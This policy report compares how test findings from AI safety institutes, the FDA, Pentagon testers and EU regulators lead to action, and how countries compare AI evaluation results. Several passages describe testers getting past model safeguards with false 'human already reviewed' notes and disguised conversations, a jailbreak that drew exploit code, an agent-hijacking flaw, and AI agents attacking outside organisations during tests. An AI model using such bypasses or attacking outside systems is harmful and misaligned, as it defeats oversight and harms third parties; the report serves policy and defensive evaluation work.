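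A different sponsor would reduce this problem. NIST has sponsored a cybersecurity FFRDC, run by MITRE, since 2014. CAISI could use that centre or a new one to check the NSA's judgements. The Commerce Department could still end the work, as the Pentagon did with IDA, unless Congress funded it for several years at a time. CAISI would also need its own copy of the test data and enough staff to question the centre's findings. It would struggle to provide either on a budget of $10 million.

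## What a test result can make happen

Even a testing body with skilled staff, its own data and freedom to publish needs someone to act on its findings. Depending on the law, a bad result can lead to anything from advice the maker may ignore to a ban on selling the product.

| Force of a finding | Institution | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the maker | UK AISI | The developer decides whether to repair its safeguards |
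| Public report | US New Car Assessment Program | Buyers see fewer stars, but the car stays on sale |
| Required report to a legislature | DOT&E | The Pentagon and Congress decide whether to keep buying the weapon |
| Condition of purchase | NIST's encryption programme | Federal agencies may not buy the product |
| Refusal of sale | FDA | The company may not sell the drug |

The legal force of a test result doesn't reliably predict its effect. The car programme has crashed new cars into barriers since the late 1970s and only publishes ratings, yet manufacturers advertise five stars and design cars to earn them. A condition of purchase matters little to a company that doesn't sell to the government, and an official with a strong formal power may never use it.

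### A cancelled gun and a fighter in service

In the early 1980s the US Army began buying the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun built by Ford Aerospace to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying planes. The Army wanted 618 of them. After the gun did poorly in early trials, the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, put off further purchases until soldiers had tried it under realistic conditions.

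In the spring of 1985, Army crews used the Sergeant York in mock battles in California and fired live ammunition at drones in New Mexico. DOT&E assessed the results itself and concluded that the weapon improved on the Army's existing gun but did not protect troops adequately in simulated combat and was too often out of action. On 27 August Weinberger cancelled the programme. The Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion, and finishing would have cost about $3 billion more.

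DOT&E had no power to stop the gun programme. Its findings mattered because Weinberger had agreed to wait for them and most of the money was still unspent. He cancelled the gun partly because Soviet helicopters could by then fire missiles from beyond its range of about four kilometres, but the tests also made it much harder for the Army to argue that the gun was good enough to buy in the meantime.

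Thirty years later the Marine Corps put a version of the F-35 fighter into service against the same office's advice. In May 2015 the Marines flew six of the jets from the assault ship USS Wasp and called the exercise a success. DOT&E's director, Michael Gilmore, wrote in July that the exercise had not shown the aircraft to be effective or suitable for any kind of combat, or ready to deploy. On a typical day the Marines could keep only two or three of the six fit to fly. The exercise had also left out much of what a real deployment involves, such as the other types of aircraft that would normally share the deck. On 31 July the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat.

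The decision belonged to the Marine Corps, which had old aircraft to replace and no other new jet to replace them with. It also expected later software to remove many of the limits. Combat did not test the squadron's readiness right away, since Marine F-35s did not make their first combat strike until September 2018. By law, the Pentagon could not move a weapon like the F-35 to full-rate production until DOT&E had reported on its operational tests, but "low-rate" production could continue before then. When the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s, so there was little left for the report to change.

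### The power to refuse a medicine

Unlike the Marines, a drug company cannot decide for itself whether to go ahead. It may not sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, however confident it is in the drug.

The FDA's power was weaker when the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, repeatedly found the evidence of safety incomplete and made the company submit more each time. During the delay, doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. But Kelsey could block only sales. Richardson-Merrell had already given about 2.5 million tablets to American doctors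 as an experimental drug, and the FDA later traced 17 cases of birth defects in the United States. In October 1962 Congress required the agency's explicit approval for every new drug, required proof that the drug worked, and tightened the rules on experimental use.

This power changes what companies do long before they apply. They ask FDA staff what evidence the agency will accept, and design trials costing many millions of dollars around the answer. In a 2014 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA examined 302 applications for new active substances between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them at the first attempt. It eventually approved another 71 after the companies supplied more evidence or corrected faults, with a median delay of 435 days.

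The main difference from voluntary testing is that under the FDA's system the company, not the tester, loses when the evidence is late. A drug company loses sales every day that its data are incomplete, so it has a strong reason to produce them. If a voluntary AI tester runs out of time, the developer releases the model and the tester loses its chance to influence the release. The drawback of the FDA's system is that patients wait for good drugs as well as bad ones. Most frontier models would no longer be at the frontier after a delay of 435 days.

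### Advice that developers followed

Most AI testers have little power to act on their results. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the named safety or evaluation institutes in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had enforcement powers, including those of Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Japan, Korea and Singapore. Eleven of the jurisdictions had some kind of evaluation body, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings. The study did not cover the United States or China.

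The rules are also weak. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that the study found, only six were in binding law, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Most named a type of test but did not specify what score would count as a failure, so an official cannot refuse a model for failing it. Japan has gone a little further. Its 2026 guideline for government buyers requires checks before an AI system goes into use and again after a major update to the model, but it binds only companies that sell to the state.

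Government testers have prompted a developer to fix its safeguards even when they could only advise. In September 2025 Anthropic described how UK AISI and CAISI had attacked early versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past the classifiers by adding notes that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the text, and by disguising a harmful conversation. Anthropic fixed the first weakness and redesigned its safeguards in response to the second, instead of just blocking that one trick.

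OpenAI gave a similar account the same month. UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI responded by changing its software and retraining classifiers. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, though it had already released the product.

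These accounts come from the developers, who have reason to publicise cases where they responded well. They all concern faults that a developer would want to fix anyway, because a hijacked agent or a broken safeguard is bad for business. They are good evidence that companies listen to competent testers, but much weaker evidence of what a company would do if a tester advised it to delay a profitable model for six months.

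### Europe's powers and their use so far

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers commitments in a structured dialogue before any such request, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition cases.

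Under Article 101, the Commission can fine developers that refuse access, give misleading information, ignore a request under Article 93 or break their duties under the Act. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The procedural rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page reproduces, took effect on 10 August 2026.

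The Commission had not publicly used either article by 6 December 2026. It prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it told developers would continue as the "first tool of choice" (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A week later, the Commission said more than 30 companies had received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports.

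The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October after their AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

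An investigation would face a legal difficulty because the attacks happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers would not cover the stage at which these models did the most damage. Kelsey, similarly, could stop sales of thalidomide but not its distribution as an experimental drug.

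### The withdrawal of June 2026

The United States has no law like Article 93, but it was the first country to force a frontier model off the market. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

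On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take them down.

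Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. The company now needed government approval to give any foreign national access to either model, in any country, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (Fortune, 2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not ban use by Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

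The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

Anthropic engineers then worked in Washington with several agencies. An unnamed official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops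 the reported technique over 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

### The test evidence behind the order

The government has published no test that supported the order. The best-documented evidence is Amazon's report, which Anthropic later reviewed with the government. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details.

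Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an interest in this result, but outside experts took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

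Officials disagreed, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic's comparison shows that the tasks in the report were easy, but it does not by itself show that the bypass would have failed on hard tasks that only Fable 5 could do. To settle that, a tester would try the bypass on a range of difficult targets and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Neither side has published such a test, though Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to its strongest models.

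There is some evidence that the government ran its own tests. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. An official told Axios that the government tested the models once it was clear the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after it sent the letter. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the order, so any test before the letter must have been short. CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the testers' opinion of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an order that treated them as a threat to national security.

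Because the evidence is secret, other explanations have circulated, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes two. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. The other is that the order continued the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. There is no public proof of either. A published test result would have given people something to check, though it would not have stopped the speculation.

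Tech Policy Press describes the disagreement of principle behind the case. One side holds that controlling a model when comparable ones are already available hurts American firms and their allies while denying attackers little. The other holds that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a danger is new may act too late. The second argument is a good reason for a brief emergency pause but a weaker one for keeping a model offline for nearly three weeks, because testers could have compared it with its rivals in that time.

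### Should the tester also enforce?

The case for giving testers power is that developers respond to it. After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler said that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the voluntary testing scheme. Europe saw a hint of the same effect before its powers began. In the spring OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic, under pressure to do the same with Mythos, had not agreed. The privacy association IAPP reported a Commission spokesman's reply that from August the Commission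 would get that access "if needed". The different responses suggest that the prospect of a legal power persuades some developers and not others.

A body that both tests and enforces can also act faster, because its testers do not have to convince another agency that a result is serious and its enforcers understand what the result means. But the Cutter incident shows that combining the two functions is not enough, because the laboratory that ignored Bernice Eddy's warning also had the power to hold back the vaccine.

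The first argument against attaching consequences to test results is that developers would share less. A company that expects a bad result to block a product launch will send lawyers to meetings, hand over only what the law requires and keep unfinished models away from the testers. The repairs of 2025 came from informal work on early versions, and a cautious company would cut that kind of access first. So far this is a prediction. Anthropic became more cooperative after June, but it had little choice, and other developers may have concluded that telling the government about a release gives them no protection.

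Power also attracts political pressure, as Allen Astin found when the Post Office acted on his Bureau's battery tests. Billions of dollars may depend on one test result for a frontier model, and both the developer and its rivals have reason to lobby the people who sign it. In June, the first complaints came from other companies, including one that sells its own AI models. An enforcer can also become reluctant to find fault with a product it has approved. David Graham, an FDA scientist who had studied the painkiller Vioxx, told the Senate in 2004 that the agency's drug-approval staff had resisted his evidence of harm. The agency disputed his account.

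Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked that same month for safeguards against political favouritism in any such power. The American arrangement in June had neither such a process nor such safeguards. CAISI and the export-control bureau are separate offices in the same department, but no published rule required the bureau to have a test finding before acting, or to explain afterwards how it had used one.

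American aviation offers a way to keep the two functions apart while ensuring that findings get a response. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot ground an aircraft or fine its maker. Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s so that it could criticise the regulators. When the board sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses. Courts may not use the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for manufacturers to help with an investigation.

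A law could give the Commerce Department ten days to answer a serious finding from CAISI, since ninety would be too long for AI. It could also end an emergency order after two weeks unless the department sent Congress the test evidence, in classified form if necessary. Under such a rule, Anthropic would still have lost its models on 12 June, but by 26 June officials would have had to send Congress their test evidence or let the order lapse.

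## Comparing results between countries

An official who acts on a test result needs to know whether another laboratory would get the same result. Repeating a test shows a laboratory how much its results vary, but not whether a fault in its method shifts them all in the same direction. In autumn 2024 the Singaporean, British and American AI institutes gave the same mathematics test to the same model. Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent and the American score was 96.4 percent. Repeating its own test would not have shown the Singaporean team that its settings were lowering the model's score by about six points.

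### How measurement institutes compare results

National measurement institutes deal with this problem by all measuring the same object. One institute, the pilot laboratory, chooses something stable, such as a resistor or a metal weight, measures it and sends it to the others with written instructions. Each institute reports a value and an uncertainty without seeing anyone else's result. The pilot laboratory measures the object again at the end, in case it changed on the journey.

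Suppose the pilot laboratory measures a resistor at 100.004 ohms, give or take 0.003, and a second laboratory measures it at 100.007, give or take 0.004. Both margins are meant to hold 95 percent of the time. The results differ by 0.003 ohms, which is less than the combined uncertainty of √(0.003² + 0.004²), or 0.005, so the two laboratories agree. A third laboratory reports 100.014, give or take 0.004. Its result differs from the pilot laboratory's by 0.010 ohms, twice the combined uncertainty, so it has to find its mistake or raise its stated uncertainty to nearly 0.010. Real comparisons usually calculate a reference value from several laboratories' results, but the reasoning is the same.

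In October 1999 the directors of measurement institutes from 38 countries signed a Mutual Recognition Arrangement based on such comparisons. Each institute lists what it can measure and how accurately, and experts from other institutes review the list. A public database holds the lists and the comparison results. Members recognise each other's calibration certificates for the listed measurements, so an exporter may not need to have an instrument calibrated again abroad. A small country's institute can be a full member even if it lists only a few measurements.

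Europe's medicine control laboratories have gone further, because EU countries must by law accept each other's batch certificates. A directorate of the Council of Europe has coordinated the laboratories as a network since the mid-1990s. The laboratories agree which tests to repeat for each type of vaccine or blood product, use common reference materials and audit one another. They also test identical samples to see whether their results match, and divide up checks on medicines already on sale to avoid duplicate work.

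Recognition of this kind requires more than good measurements. Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control had released vaccine batches for the whole EU. When Britain left the single market at the end of 2020, EU countries stopped accepting the institute's certificates, although its tests were as good as before.

### Three joint tests of AI models

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published results from three joint exercises. The first, in October and November 2024, was the most similar to the resistor comparison. Three institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores.

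| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The teams shared their code and records and traced the mathematics gap to differences in how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. The reading gap came from different instructions, not a mistake. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the others gave basic ones. In effect, the teams measured different things, as two laboratories would if they measured a metal bar at different temperatures.

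The margins in the table are much too small to account for such differences. On the reading test, the British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, more than twenty times either margin. The mathematics margins match the sampling error for a test of 1,319 questions, the length of GSM8K. But all three teams used the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain a gap between their scores. A measurement institute's stated uncertainty includes error from its equipment and procedure. An AI tester could make a similar estimate by running several reasonable set-ups and publishing the spread, which the network found useful in this exercise.

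An open-weight model is in some ways better to circulate than a resistor, because every copy is identical and none wears out. But institutes can still run it differently, for example by using different hardware or rounding its weights to save memory.

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore and Japan led this part. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with these prompts. Another model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. On average, one model gave acceptable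 answers 85 percent of the time and the other 74 percent. Both were generally somewhat weaker outside English.

The automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 19 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones. It often approved answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the grader caught only 41 of them. A country that relied on the grader would have reported a failure rate of 10 percent instead of 20. The Japanese reviewers could see the grader's verdicts as they worked, which may have led them to agree with it more often. Measurement institutes keep results apart for this reason, and in the third exercise the grader's verdicts were on a separate sheet.

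Some differences between countries were not errors. Unlike electrical resistance, the harmfulness of an answer can depend on local law and language. Canada's reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright there since 2016, so a prompt asking a model to copy one did not test respect for copyright. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. French and English reviewers also disagreed about how much detail turned an answer into usable instructions.

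Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large, using a public benchmark and one built by France. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on prompts and software in advance this time, which made the results quicker to review.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and the agents used simulated tools. The models passed 46 and 23 percent of tasks on average. These figures reflect skill as well as safety, because agents failed some harmless tasks for technical reasons. Each model also had only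 one run per language, so a gap of a few points means little. Two automatic graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the European AI Office ran two open-weight models with a common set-up, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most, while changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the token budget above 1 million hardly helped. Less than a year later, UK AISI found that newer models kept improving with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. If the members had fixed a standard budget in 2025, their results would have been comparable but would soon have understated the danger.

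In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises testers always to score models in the same way, but to let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. This advice is sensible and would have helped to explain the reading scores of 2024. But the guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, and for tests of agents it mostly refers readers to other documents. Governments rely heavily on both kinds of test to judge the risk from hacking.

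### Who designed the tests and who ran them

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) records what each of the ten members did in the three exercises.

| Member | Exercises it led, at least in part | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or designed new parts for |
|---|---|---|---|
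| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study separates two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to models that a test needs. Members that led an exercise had both. Kenya gained some design authority but no infrastructure authority. In the 2025 exercise on agents, it wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The European AI Office was in the opposite position, running hacking tests that others had designed.

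National wealth does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either. It translated prompts, reviewed answers and wrote analyses. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published reports cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to do more, and that countries may have had roles the reports don't mention.

They also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. Although this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat a test, it still matters in practice. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice that the automatic graders did badly in Kiswahili, but they did not control the graders and have no documented right to run the test again.

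### Build, specialise or rely on partners

A smaller state that wanted a full testing body would need something like UK AISI's £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Even then, it might not get access to unreleased models, because a state with a small market has little to offer developers in return. A full testing body makes sense for the EU, which has legal powers over developers and can share the cost among its members, but it makes sense for few countries the size of Kenya or even Australia.

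Relying entirely on partners is cheap but risky. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from UK AISI, and any country that depended on British results would have lost them too. Partners also test for the risks that worry them, and Britain has little reason to check whether a model helps fraudsters who write in Kiswahili.

Specialising is the better choice for most smaller states, and both older networks show that it can work. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) recommended that the network choose work in which members achieve more together than separately. Languages and local law are examples. But the older networks also check their specialists' work, and a specialist that only sends tasks to another laboratory cannot check others' work in return. Adan and colleagues therefore want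 each participant to lead at least one part of an exercise and to have its own access to the models.

A small institute could afford a modest version of this. It could run an open-weight model on Cybench, the public hacking benchmark in the joint exercises, and compare its score with a partner's before trusting that partner's results on closed models. Running each of the 40 tasks ten times would cost about $4,000 at the $10 per attempt that UK AISI paid in its March 2026 tests. Staff would cost more than computing, but they need not all be civil servants. Australia brought in researchers from five outside organisations for the exercise on agents, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*.

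The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises useful advice from France's institute on how to spend a small budget. Evaluators should first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

Australia signed an agreement with Britain in May 2026, while it was still setting up its own institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information and expertise, doing joint research, and supporting the international network. It does not mention access to unreleased models or accepting each other's results. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States was more ambitious, covering joint testing,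 shared access to models and staff exchanges, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. That agreement did not prevent the interruption of September 2026. A new institute will probably benefit more at first from learning from experienced testers than from a promise of access that Britain might be unable to keep.

### When the findings are secret

The most useful information is often the hardest to share. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold material such as hacking tasks, data on chemical or biological weapons, and methods of defeating safeguards. Governments can also classify the score itself.

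Four of the network's ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) already share intelligence closely with one another and with New Zealand. The other six would need separate agreements to receive a classified American finding. A country that receives one normally needs the sender's permission to pass it on. If the National Security Agency told Britain that a model had crossed its secret hacking threshold, Britain could not simply warn Kenya or publish the evidence to justify keeping the model out of British hospitals.

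Two institutes that cannot see each other's secret tests could run a similar, unclassified test on the same open-weight model. If their scores agreed, each would have some reason to trust the other's secret results, as long as the secret tests resembled the unclassified one. UK AISI and CAISI have already tested Kimi K3 together and published the results, so the practical obstacles are small.

The International Atomic Energy Agency collects dust from nuclear sites on cotton swipes and sends samples to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so the analysts do not know where the dust came from. AI institutes could compare secret evidence in the same way by exchanging transcripts for scoring, with the names of the model and its developer removed. This would work for tests of fraud or privacy. A transcript of a successful cyber-attack is harder to make safe because the method itself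 is the dangerous part.
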